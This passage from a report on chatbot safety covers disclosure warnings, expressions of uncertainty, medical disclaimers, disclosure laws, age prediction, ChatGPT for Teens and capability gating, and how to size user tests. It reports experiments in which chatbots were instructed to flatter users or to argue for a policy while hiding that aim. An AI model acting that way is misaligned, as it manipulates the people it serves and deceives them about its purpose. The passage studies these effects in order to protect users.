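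Specific warnings look more promising. In one study in the review, people who read a description of where an AI system tended to fail became better at spotting its errors in three kinds of task. A company that knows its chatbot confuses children's doses with adults' could warn users of this when they ask about children's medicines, though fixing the problem would be better.

### Warnings about flattery

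Flattery is harder to warn people about because they enjoy it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified.

One group of participants saw no label during the conversation. A second group saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI and not human, and a third saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth group saw that warning with an added sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

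The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The flattery warnings made people trust the chatbot less and find it less objective, but did not reliably make them less sure they had been in the right or more willing to make amends. Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) reported the same pattern in pooled studies with 3,982 participants. Warnings changed how people rated flattering chatbots but not how much the chatbots persuaded them.

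The contrast in the first of these studies is less sharp than its title suggests. These are the effects in standard deviations, compared with no label:

| Outcome | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
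| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Trust in the chatbot's performance and people's belief that they were right fell by almost the same amount, though only the drop in trust is statistically significant. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the drop in people's belief that they were right could be as large as about 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen as the smallest meaningful effect. So the warnings may have made people slightly less sure of themselves. There is stronger evidence that the warnings, or at least the longer one, had no effect on people's willingness to make amends.

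All of these effects are small. A drop of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Neither warning changed how understood and cared for people felt, and that feeling may be a large part of why flattery works.

### Warnings about motives

Disclosure has done much better against political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the UK talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the policy and to hide that this was its goal. It behaved the same way with everyone, and only the disclosure differed:

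| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The same label with the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label didn't help because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, 98% to 99% said so. Afterwards, 97.8% of the people who had seen the label remembered it, but almost 30% of those who had seen no label also thought they remembered one.

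A vaguer warning also worked. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read a short text explaining that people can instruct an LLM to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side of an issue. Warnings reduced how much people's attitudes changed by 48%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference beyond the general warning. The warnings also didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI more broadly.

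A warning about motives is probably easier to use than a warning about mistakes. People may not be able to recognise an error, but most adults have had a lot of practice judging the motives of salespeople and politicians. In the UK experiment, people came up with more counterarguments after seeing the chatbot's instructions.

This doesn't explain why warnings about flattery do so little, since they also describe how a chatbot may try to win someone over. Perhaps flattery is harder to resist because resisting it may mean admitting that you owe somebody an apology, while resisting a political argument usually lets you keep an opinion you like. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their disclosure worked less well on people who already supported the policy, so this can't be the full explanation.

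In both sets of experiments, the warning was also always relevant, because everyone who read it was about to talk to a chatbot that was trying to change their mind. If the same text appeared above every recipe and spreadsheet, people would probably stop noticing it. The warning might also make people resist good arguments, such as those a chatbot uses to talk somebody out of a conspiracy theory.

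Disclosure can damage the product's reputation too. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who learned about a chatbot's manipulative tactics changed their beliefs less and rated it as much less ethical and reliable. This is good for users, but it gives a company whose chatbot uses such tactics a strong reason not to disclose them.

### "I'm not sure"

A model usually has some internal measure of how likely its answer is to be right, but users don't see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this measure with people's judgments. The 301 participants each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

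The researchers scored these estimates by how often a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal measures scored between 75% and 78%, but people scored only 59% or 60%. The internal measures contained useful information about the models' reliability, but very little of it reached the reader.

The researchers then changed how the answers expressed confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". People understood these phrases and adjusted their estimates. But they also gave higher ratings to longer answers, even though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a problem for chatbots, which tend to give long explanations partly because people prefer them, and a wrong answer may be more dangerous when it is long.

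The researchers simulated matching the wording to the model's real confidence by keeping only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to fit it. People's estimates of whether the model was right were then more accurate, but the answers they chose themselves were not. They mostly didn't know enough to improve on the model. In the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

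An expression of doubt therefore works best when it includes a next step. "I'm not sure, so ask a pharmacist before taking any more" is much more useful than "I'm not sure" to someone who doesn't know the right dose.

People can act on an AI tool's expressions of doubt when they have other information. In a 2024 experiment led by Sunnie Kim, 404 people answered medical questions with an AI search tool and could also consult other sources. When the tool began an answer with "I'm not sure, but", they agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

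### Sources, explanations and good intentions

A link to a source gives the user a place to check an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions and answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources.

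Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is the effect a safety case needs. Contradictions within an explanation made people more suspicious, but this finding is less certain because the contradictions weren't planted and appeared in only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers.

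It isn't clear how much sources would help outside an experiment. People in the trivia study barely used the chatbot's links, and Kim and colleagues cite evaluations in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources. A careless user may see a row of links and assume that the answer is well supported without opening any. The company can reduce this risk by having software confirm that each source supports the answer before displaying the link.

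In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues tested a set of safety cues on 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over in 2025. Participants looked at screenshots of a chatbot's advice about travel and sleep. Half saw versions that also had source labels and a reminder to check with an authoritative source or a professional. The average intention to check was 4.72 on a seven-point scale with the cues and 4.41 without them. Intention to rely on the advice hardly differed between the groups. These scores reflect what people said they would do, which is much easier than actually checking.

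To get some evidence on behaviour, the researchers put a small, optional panel of source information after the questions. Of the people who saw the cues, 42% opened it, compared with 27% of those who didn't. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the result was also compatible with no effect. For example, 30% of the people who saw the cues had been to college, compared with 14% of the others. Opening a panel in a survey takes much less effort than phoning a doctor.

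The labels in Yu and colleagues' screenshots were placeholders, such as "authoritative source A", with no real documents behind them. This was reasonable in an experiment, but it would be misleading in a real product, because people could take the labels as evidence that somebody had checked the advice.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Meanwhile, models have largely stopped adding medical disclaimers to their answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted how often a model stated that it wasn't a medical professional or that its answer couldn't replace professional advice:

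| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 baseline is weak because the researchers tested only one model from that year, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also used the models through APIs, so they wouldn't have seen a footer in the consumer app. The decline across the later years is still clear.

The paper reports a similar fall for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't fit the paper's results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of images, depending on the type of image. Weighting the four models from 2025 equally gives an average of about 10%.

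If general disclaimers do as little as the experiments suggest, losing them probably hasn't hurt many people. Even on the generous assumption that 24% of users act on a disclaimer, as in the painkiller example, putting disclaimers on 26.3% of answers would lead only about six users in 100 to check. Answers about medicines had almost no disclaimers to lose, because GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to only 0.3% of them, compared with 80.7% of its answers about mental health.

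Sharma and colleagues didn't count phrases such as "consult your physician", because these don't describe the model's limits. Their figures therefore can't show whether models have also become less likely to tell people to see a doctor. A decline in this advice would be more worrying, because a patient with chest pain needs to know to call an ambulance far more than they need to know that a chatbot has no medical licence.

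Researchers have recommended putting a disclaimer on every medical answer and adapting it to how serious the case is. Adapting it is a good idea, but if every answer had a disclaimer, people would get used to ignoring them, including the few that matter.

### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly required the disclosure with the least evidence behind it, a statement that the user is dealing with a machine. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. Its first paragraph requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with AI. This duty covers ordinary consumer chatbots, unlike the duties for high-risk systems.

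The duty doesn't apply where the fact is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". An inattentive user is none of these things, at least for the moment. The exception probably does little harm with a product like ChatGPT, which hardly anybody mistakes for a human. It matters more for a voice on the phone or a customer service chat, where people may not know that they are talking to an AI.

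California and New York have passed laws about companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. These were the main disclosure rules for such products in the two states in December 2026:

| Law | Who must learn that the chatbot isn't human | When | In effect since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Anyone, unless it is obvious | By the first interaction | 2 August 2026 |
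| California's SB 243 | Anyone who could reasonably be misled | The law sets no interval for adults | 1 January 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Users the operator knows are children | At least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's AI companion law | All users | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours of continued use | 5 November 2025 |

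In addition to labels, California's law requires operators to have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

EU rules on political advertising come closer to what worked in the experiments. Advertisers must label political adverts, name the sponsor and explain any targeting that used personal data. The rules don't cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest applying the same principle to them, so that users learn a persuasive chatbot's aim as well as what it is. Because a campaign could lie about the aim, they argue that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

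### Whether reminders can hurt

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminders that a chatbot isn't human may harm some of the people they are supposed to protect. People who seek out a companion chatbot generally know that it is software. If someone is very lonely and the chatbot is their main comfort, regular reminders may mostly make them think about having nobody else. This is an opinion article and does not measure the harm.

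The available experiments don't settle the matter. In the flattery study, a banner stating that the chatbot was not human didn't make people feel any less understood, but the participants were paid for one short conversation with a chatbot they had no attachment to. By contrast, Yin, Jia and Wakslak found in 2024 that a message made people feel less heard when it was labelled as written by AI. Neither result shows what happens to an isolated person who sees such reminders for months.

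A reminder that a chatbot isn't a person is most useful to someone who is confused about that, such as a young child. Allan Brooks would have learned nothing from it, since he knew he was talking to ChatGPT and his false beliefs were about mathematics. As with break reminders, companies can better judge when to step in from a user's messages than from a timer. They could remind people who seem confused about what they are talking to, and help lonely or distressed users reach another person. California and New York allow this but also require the scheduled reminders.

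### The case for telling people anyway

Disclosure still has much in its favour. An adult who wants a chatbot's opinion about a medicine can read the notice and carry on, but a refusal takes the decision away. People also have a reasonable claim to know what they are using, even if it doesn't change what they do.

A notice is only a line of text, and it could bring a large benefit even if it rarely worked. If it persuaded 1% of a billion weekly users to check one answer a week, they would make 10 million checks. If one in every 1,000 answers contained a dangerous error, about 10,000 of those checks would be of dangerous answers. Even if people found only half of the errors, they would catch about 5,000 a week.

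Disclosure can also make companies more careful, even when it doesn't protect the person reading it. Once an operator publishes its procedure for responding to suicidal users, a journalist or a court can compare it with what the chatbot did. In the UK experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. The plain AI label had no such effect, so a company has to disclose something informative before anyone can hold it to account.

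These benefits disappear if the company treats the notice as a substitute for fixing the product. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warnings offer a false sense of protection, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation posting the disclaimer often also advertises the system as reliable. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. In a safety case, a general disclaimer should count as adding nothing to the user catch rate until the company has measured its effect.

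## Capability gating: who can use what, and when

Capability gating makes a function available only to certain users, in certain conditions or for certain tasks. Unlike a disclaimer, which users can ignore, it can protect people who never read warnings. One of the best examples is the automated external defibrillator found in airports and railway stations, which lets bystanders do a job that once needed an expert.

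### A shock only when the heart needs one

In many cardiac arrests, the heart goes into ventricular fibrillation, quivering instead of pumping blood. A prompt electric shock can restore a normal rhythm. According to *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (Beckers, Fries and colleagues, 2005), each minute without treatment lowers the survival rate by a further 10%. A shock can't help someone who has merely fainted and could harm them, so defibrillators used to need an operator who could read a heart trace.

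An automated external defibrillator (AED) allows a shock based on the patient's heart rhythm, regardless of the user's training. A bystander sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and the device analyses the rhythm. If a shock could help, the AED charges and prompts the bystander to press a button, or on some models delivers the shock automatically. Otherwise it withholds the shock.

AEDs very rarely give a shock they shouldn't. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) examined 3,448 heart rhythms from real emergencies and found two inappropriate shocks. Missed shocks were much more common. Patients got no shock for 130 of the treatable rhythms, or about 19%. The device caused 55 of these failures and the operator caused 70.

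Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, found a similar pattern in 3,310 later analyses. About 4% contained errors, and 72% of those errors came from the operator or the circumstances. Eight operators switched the defibrillator off after it advised a shock.

Researchers have also tested untrained people's use of AEDs on manikins. *The general public's ability to operate automated external defibrillator* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 1999 study in which 15 sixth-grade children delivered a shock in 90 seconds on average, compared with 67 seconds for trained ambulance staff. All the children placed the pads acceptably. Beckers and colleagues tested 236 medical students in their first weeks at university. Without any instruction, 95.8% delivered a shock, in 81 seconds on average.

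Dong and colleagues got a far worse result from 94 untrained adults in China, only 14.9% of whom did every step correctly. All 94 turned the device on, plugged in the pads and pressed the button. Most failed because of where they put the pads, which had to be within 5 centimetres of the recommended positions. Beckers and colleagues accepted a pad if it covered at least half of a target area on the chest, so the different scoring may explain some of the gap. The Chinese volunteers were also older on average, and the oldest did worst.

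The AED's designers gated the decision to shock but left pad placement to the user. Better instructions can help with placement too. *Automated external defibrillator use by untrained bystanders* (2004) compared four models, each with 16 volunteers. With two of the models, volunteers put every pad on bare skin. With the other two, 44% and 50% of the pads were not on bare skin, partly because people stuck them on top of clothing.

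Manikin studies leave out the panic of a real emergency, but Chicago's airports provide some evidence from real ones. Caffrey, Willoughby and Pepe reported that AEDs there helped resuscitate 11 people, six of whom were treated by rescuers who had never trained with or used one. Three of those rescuers had medical degrees, so they weren't quite ordinary bystanders. In four other cases, the device correctly withheld a shock.

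### The person, the situation or the request

An AED tests the situation, in this case the patient's heart rhythm. Other gates test the person using the system or what that person has asked for:

| What the gate tests | Examples | What it needs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Age, identity, profession | A document, or an estimate from behaviour | A teenager passes as an adult, or somebody borrows an account |
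| The situation | Place, speed, account state, heart rhythm | A reading that the user can't easily alter | The sensor fails, or the user changes the clock |
| The request | Topic, possible harm | A correct guess at what the user wants and why | A nurse and a poisoner ask the same question |

Tests of the situation have an advantage when they measure the danger directly. Ford lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on certain roads, and even a careful driver is at risk on an unsuitable one. Age is a much rougher guide to danger, since a lonely 19-year-old may be more vulnerable than a cheerful 16-year-old. Companies still use age because the law does, and because a chatbot company has no direct way to measure loneliness.

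### Guessing a user's age

Most websites ask for a date of birth and accept whatever the user enters. Age verification is stricter and checks an official document or a face. Age prediction estimates a person's age from their behavior, and most users don't have to do anything.

OpenAI described its age prediction system in January 2026, while introducing it in ChatGPT. According to *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may use the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the product, their pattern of use and the age of the account. Its estimate can override the date of birth the user gave. The estimate can also change later, so an adult who has used the normal version for months may suddenly be switched to the version for teenagers.

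When OpenAI's age-prediction system can't tell whether a user is an adult, it treats them as under 18, Android Authority reported at the launch. An adult can appeal through Persona, a company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, in some cases in Italy, both. Persona deletes these within seven days and tells OpenAI only the person's date of birth or estimated age. Once Persona has confirmed the person's age, OpenAI stops predicting it for that account.

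ChatGPT's age-detection system mistakes adults for minors and minors for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode and didn't want to hand over personal data to get out. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, out of roughly 100 million weekly users under 18.

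To see what such a rate means, suppose that a chatbot has 100 million users under 18 and 1.1 billion adults. It can use a lenient setting, which misses 12% of the minors and wrongly restricts 3% of the adults, or a strict one, which misses 6% and restricts 10%. Apart from the 12%, these rates are invented:

| Setting | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of everyone in teen mode |
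|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12 million | 33 million | 27% |
| Strict | 6 million | 110 million | 54% |

The strict setting protects 6 million more minors and restricts 77 million more adults, or about 13 adults for each extra minor. Because adults far outnumber minors, even a good system will restrict many adults.

That may still be a good tradeoff if the restrictions are mild. An adult in ChatGPT's teen version can still get help with a tax form or a recipe, and mainly loses access to content such as graphic violence and romantic role-play. The rule for uncertain cases, as Android Authority describes it, is therefore sensible, for much the same reason that an AED should withhold a shock when the signal is unclear.

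The tradeoff changes when a company uses the same age estimate to unlock something risky. OpenAI planned an "Adult Mode" that would allow erotic conversations, and its well-being advisers reportedly opposed it unanimously. At an error rate of 12%, the mode could have given about 12 million minors access to that content. OpenAI postponed it indefinitely.

### ChatGPT for Teens under test

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features within ordinary ChatGPT, and began to enrol every user under 18 it could detect (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Parents who link their account to their child's can also set limits and receive alerts about dangerous conversations.

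Seven weeks later, the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research group set up by the advocacy organisation Common Sense Media, published a long assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, from accounts that mostly gave the user's age as 13 to 17. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safer.

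Some of the gates worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play throughout, and it generally didn't give instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting. The institute mainly complained about people the system failed to recognise, alerts that didn't arrive and limits a child could get around.

To test age prediction, the institute's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds' and behaved like much younger children. Over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, they discussed puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated this age but never moved the accounts into the teen version.

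*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the system deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks. OpenAI said that users get added protections in the meantime, but weaker ones than known teenagers get. The test ended after one week, so it doesn't show that the system would have failed in the end.

Two weeks is still a long time for a child in trouble. A company could reasonably believe a user who claims to be 13, switch on the protections at once and let any adult who had lied appeal. Few adults would pretend to be 13 to get a more restricted chatbot. OpenAI's caution would make sense for users who claim to be adults, because teenagers have an obvious reason to lie about that.

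The alerts for parents are harder to judge. Testers set up more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as four invented teenagers in crisis for up to an hour. Every conversation explicitly mentioned suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent received an alert. Two older accounts, which had been discussing these subjects for weeks, produced four alerts in total. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

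OpenAI objected that an alert can't arrive until about three hours after the parent links the accounts, and that much of the testing took place before then. The objection weakens the institute's conclusion, because its older accounts had also been linked for much longer. The institute replied that some of the accounts that produced no alert had been linked for more than three hours, but it didn't say how many.

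Even by OpenAI's own description, a worried parent who links the accounts gets no alerts for the first three hours. OpenAI added this detail to its help page only after the institute had shared its draft.

Children can also get around the time limits. During Study Hours, which a parent can set, ChatGPT is supposed to tutor the child instead of doing the homework. The setting works by adding "@study" to the start of each message, but the child can delete the word. Once it was deleted, ChatGPT completed every assignment the testers gave it. OpenAI told Fried that this flexibility was intentional, which makes Study Hours a default that parents could easily mistake for a gate. Quiet Hours is a gate because it shuts the app, but it relied on the clock of the child's device, so the child could reopen the app by changing the time zone. OpenAI could fix this by using its own clock.

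Recognising a teenager correctly helps only if the teen version is safer. Three psychiatrists had picked out 201 of the institute's mental health prompts as needing a referral to some kind of help. The share of ChatGPT's answers that did each of these things changed after the launch:

| What the answer did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
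| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

For suicide and self-harm alone, the share of answers that included a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused the drop. OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger data showed more hotline information reaching users under 18 during the period.

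The institute has competing interests. Its parent organisation campaigns on children's safety but also receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Findings that are easy to repeat, such as the deleted "@study", don't depend on anyone's motives.

A more basic weakness of parental controls is that they protect only children whose parents use them. The Youth AI Safety Institute wrote in August that such controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. On ChatGPT, a teenager has to agree to link their account to a parent's and can end the link at any time, though ChatGPT notifies the parent. Children whose parents are too busy or too troubled to set up the controls may be the ones who most need someone to receive an alert.

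### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, restricted access more bluntly, by age. In October 2025, after several families had sued it over the deaths or injuries of teenagers who had used the service, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and lowered the limit in stages. Teenagers could still make videos and other content, and the company introduced Stories, interactive tales in which they choose between options. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the families' cases.

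Barring minors from the characters removes the hazard for every minor the company identifies. The company doesn't need a classifier to detect a crisis in the third week of a conversation, because these minors can't have that conversation. But teenagers who used the characters harmlessly, perhaps to practise a language or write fiction, also lose access.

The age restriction also depends heavily on the age check, for which Character.AI combined its own prediction model with outside services such as Persona. If the check missed 12% of minors, they would keep access to the full adult product. Those most attached to a character would have the strongest reason to evade the check.

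### Verified professionals

Developers also use gates to give some people capabilities that the public doesn't get. A request for an AI model to find weaknesses in software looks the same whether it comes from a programmer who wants to fix them or a thief who wants to break in. Refusing both would leave defenders without a useful tool.

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals verify their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and researchers who need a more permissive model can apply to a smaller programme. Verified users still may not create malware or test systems without permission. In April, Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, many of which build or maintain important software, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. In 2025, OpenAI had similarly given some vetted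 institutions a less restricted version of GPT-5 for biology work such as defending against biological attacks.

These programmes mainly defend against malicious users, and identity checks suit that purpose because someone who has shown a passport is easier to ban and prosecute. It is less clear what a credential indicates about how carefully a person will use the system.

A professional qualification shows that someone was once competent, but their skills may have faded since. Dong and colleagues gave volunteers 15 minutes of AED training, after which 70.2% could do every step correctly. Three months later, only 50.0% could, and among those aged 55 to 65 the figure fell from 67.9% to 26.1%. Airlines deal with this by requiring pilots to have flown recently and to take regular checks, but a chatbot company may verify a doctor's licence once and never again.

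A credential is almost no evidence that a user is paying attention. A tired pharmacist who copies down a dose without reading it would pass any check of identity or profession. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

Verification can make inattention more dangerous because it removes restrictions. Suppose a verified security researcher asks an agent to attack her own company's network and mistypes one digit of the address. A consumer chatbot would have refused, but the professional version might start attacking a hospital. Verifying her identity again wouldn't help. The developer could instead allow attacks only on addresses she has already proved she controls. This gate depends on the situation, so it works even when she isn't paying attention. Companies that lift protections against malice for trusted users should keep the protections against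 accidents.

### What gates cost

Checking who people are means collecting sensitive data. If half of the 33 million adults in the lenient example appealed, about 16 million people would submit a selfie or an ID. Deleting the images after a week limits the damage from a theft, but some images could still be stolen. In 2025, attackers broke into a customer service contractor for the chat app Discord and may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 people, which the contractor had been using to review appeals about age.

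People should also know what they are agreeing to. Biometric Update criticised OpenAI for calling Persona's selfie check "fast" and "simple" without plainly labelling it as biometrics or facial recognition.

Some people would benefit from a capability but can't pass its gate because, for example, they have no passport, camera or formal qualification. A study cited in *A review on initiatives for the management of daily medical emergencies* found that 11 of 36 European countries allowed only trained people to use an AED. Under such a rule, if a man collapses and nobody trained is nearby, nobody may legally give him a shock. Even the worst result for untrained users, 14.9%, is better than no shock, and the device itself prevents nearly all wrong shocks.

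Abolishing such laws wouldn't be enough to get AEDs used. The review *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports that many people know little about them, don't know where to find one or are reluctant to step in.

Other people bypass the gate. Consumer Reports points out that a teenager can avoid parental controls by opening a new ChatGPT account with a different email address, or by using ChatGPT without logging in. They can also switch to another chatbot. Open-weight models let people avoid gating most completely. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computer without an account, so no company can check the user's age, ask for a licence or alert a parent.

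Whether a gate drives people to ungated models depends on the user. A determined attacker will download whatever model is good enough, so a gate mostly delays him until open-weight models catch up. A careless adult is unlikely to install other software to avoid a safeguard he has barely noticed. A teenager who has just lost a favourite character is somewhere in between, and may switch to a companion from a company that doesn't use age prediction. Character.AI's own figures can't show whether its former users are now safer.

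### People who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer

A company worried about bad advice could let only verified professionals ask medical or legal questions. This would prevent many errors, but it would reserve the help for people who already have the knowledge and deny it to those with nobody else to ask.

For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot's advice is no advice at all. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant with an eviction notice may have only a few days to file an answer with the court. A chatbot that explains the form and the deadline could save her home, even if it gets a minor point wrong.

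In the medical benchmark by Wu and colleagues, even the worst model's answers were dangerous less often than advice to do nothing. But the benchmark measured only the models' answers, and in the Oxford trial, people using a chatbot did no better at choosing care than people using a search engine. The case for open access is therefore strongest where people have no good health service or website to use instead.

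There are good reasons to gate a few things completely, such as detailed help with making a biological weapon, where one mistake could kill thousands and hardly anyone needs the answer. Questions about painkillers and eviction notices are different, because millions of people need answers and most of them mean no harm.

The automated external defibrillator (AED) suggests a better gate for these questions. Its designers worked out which fact made a shock safe and had the machine check it, instead of requiring bystanders to prove that they were doctors. A chatbot could likewise give a child's dose only after the parent has entered the child's weight and age and the name on the bottle, and take the dose from a verified table. A parent can still misread the bottle, just as a bystander can put the pads in the wrong place, so the company would have to find out how often parents make this mistake.

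## Testing safety claims with ordinary users

To find out how often parents misread a medicine bottle, a company has to watch parents use one. Before the test starts, it needs a claim that the results could prove wrong. A claim like "Our chatbot is safe for the public" is too vague, because the company can reply that the parents who made mistakes weren't typical or hadn't followed the instructions.

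A testable safety claim might be that, after a month of using the chatbot, at least 99% of adults with no medical training measure out a safe dose of a common painkiller for a child, given only the instructions in the app. This claim specifies the users, the instruction, the task, the amount of earlier use and the success rate. A company could make a failing product pass by changing any of these. It could recruit nurses, add a ten-minute lesson, ask only about adult doses, test people on their first day or lower the target to 90%. It should write down all five, along with its definition of a safe dose, before it sees any results.

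### How many people to test

Suppose 20 parents take the test and all of them measure a safe dose. The company may simply have been lucky. If the true success rate is p, the chance that all n testers succeed is p multiplied by itself n times. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which this chance is only 5%, and to treat anything lower as ruled out:

lowest plausible success rate = 0.05^(1/n)

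For 20 testers this is about 86%, so one parent in seven could still be getting the dose wrong. Larger tests rule out more:

| Testers, all of whom succeed | Lowest plausible success rate | Possible failures among 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 1.4 million |
| 59 | 95% | 500,000 |
| 299 | 99% | 100,000 |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 29,956 | 99.99% | 1,000 |

If no tester fails, dividing three by the number of testers gives roughly the highest plausible failure rate. The same arithmetic applies to the controllability classes for cars. To show that 99% of drivers can avoid harm from a fault, a carmaker would need to test 299 drivers and have all of them avoid it.

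With one failure, the company needs about 4,700 testers instead of 3,000 to show 99.9% safety. A good product can also fail by bad luck. If one user in 10,000 makes a dangerous mistake, a test of 3,000 people will include at least one such mistake about a quarter of the time. So it is usually better to plan a larger test that allows a few failures than a smaller one that allows none.

For a product with many millions of users, no practical test is large enough to rule out rare harms. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million people, and a test that large amounts to releasing the product. The company can gather more evidence by also testing the software without users, since a computer can put 300,000 questions to a model overnight. It can also release the product to a few thousand people first and give more people access as the evidence grows.

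Measuring the user catch rate takes fewer people because the company can plant errors in the chatbot's answers. If users catch about 20% of them, 250 people are enough to measure the rate to within five percentage points. Without planted errors, a chatbot that makes one dangerous error per 1,000 answers would have to give 250,000 answers to produce 250 chances to catch one. The company needs a separate group of 250 people for each kind of error.

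All of these figures hold only if the testers are a random sample of the real users. If 1% of users have poor eyesight, a test of 3,000 people will include only about 30 of them, and 30 successes show only that at least 90% of this group can manage. The questions are a sample too. If a chatbot reliably fails on 5% of topics, a test that uses ten random topics has a 60% chance of including none of them, however many people take part.

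Cost is a weak reason for a large company not to test with ordinary users. The Oxford medical trial paid each participant £2.25. At that rate, paying 3,000 people would cost £6,750, though staff and longer studies would add a lot.

### Fifty children and a bottle

American rules on child-resistant packaging set a pass mark for tests with children about four years old. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission describes the test in its *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015). A tester sits with two children in a familiar place, such as their nursery school, gives each a package and says, "Please try to open this for me." After five minutes, the tester opens another package in front of them without explaining how. The tester then tells the children that they can use their teeth and gives them five more minutes.

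According to CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, at least 85% of the children tested must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten.

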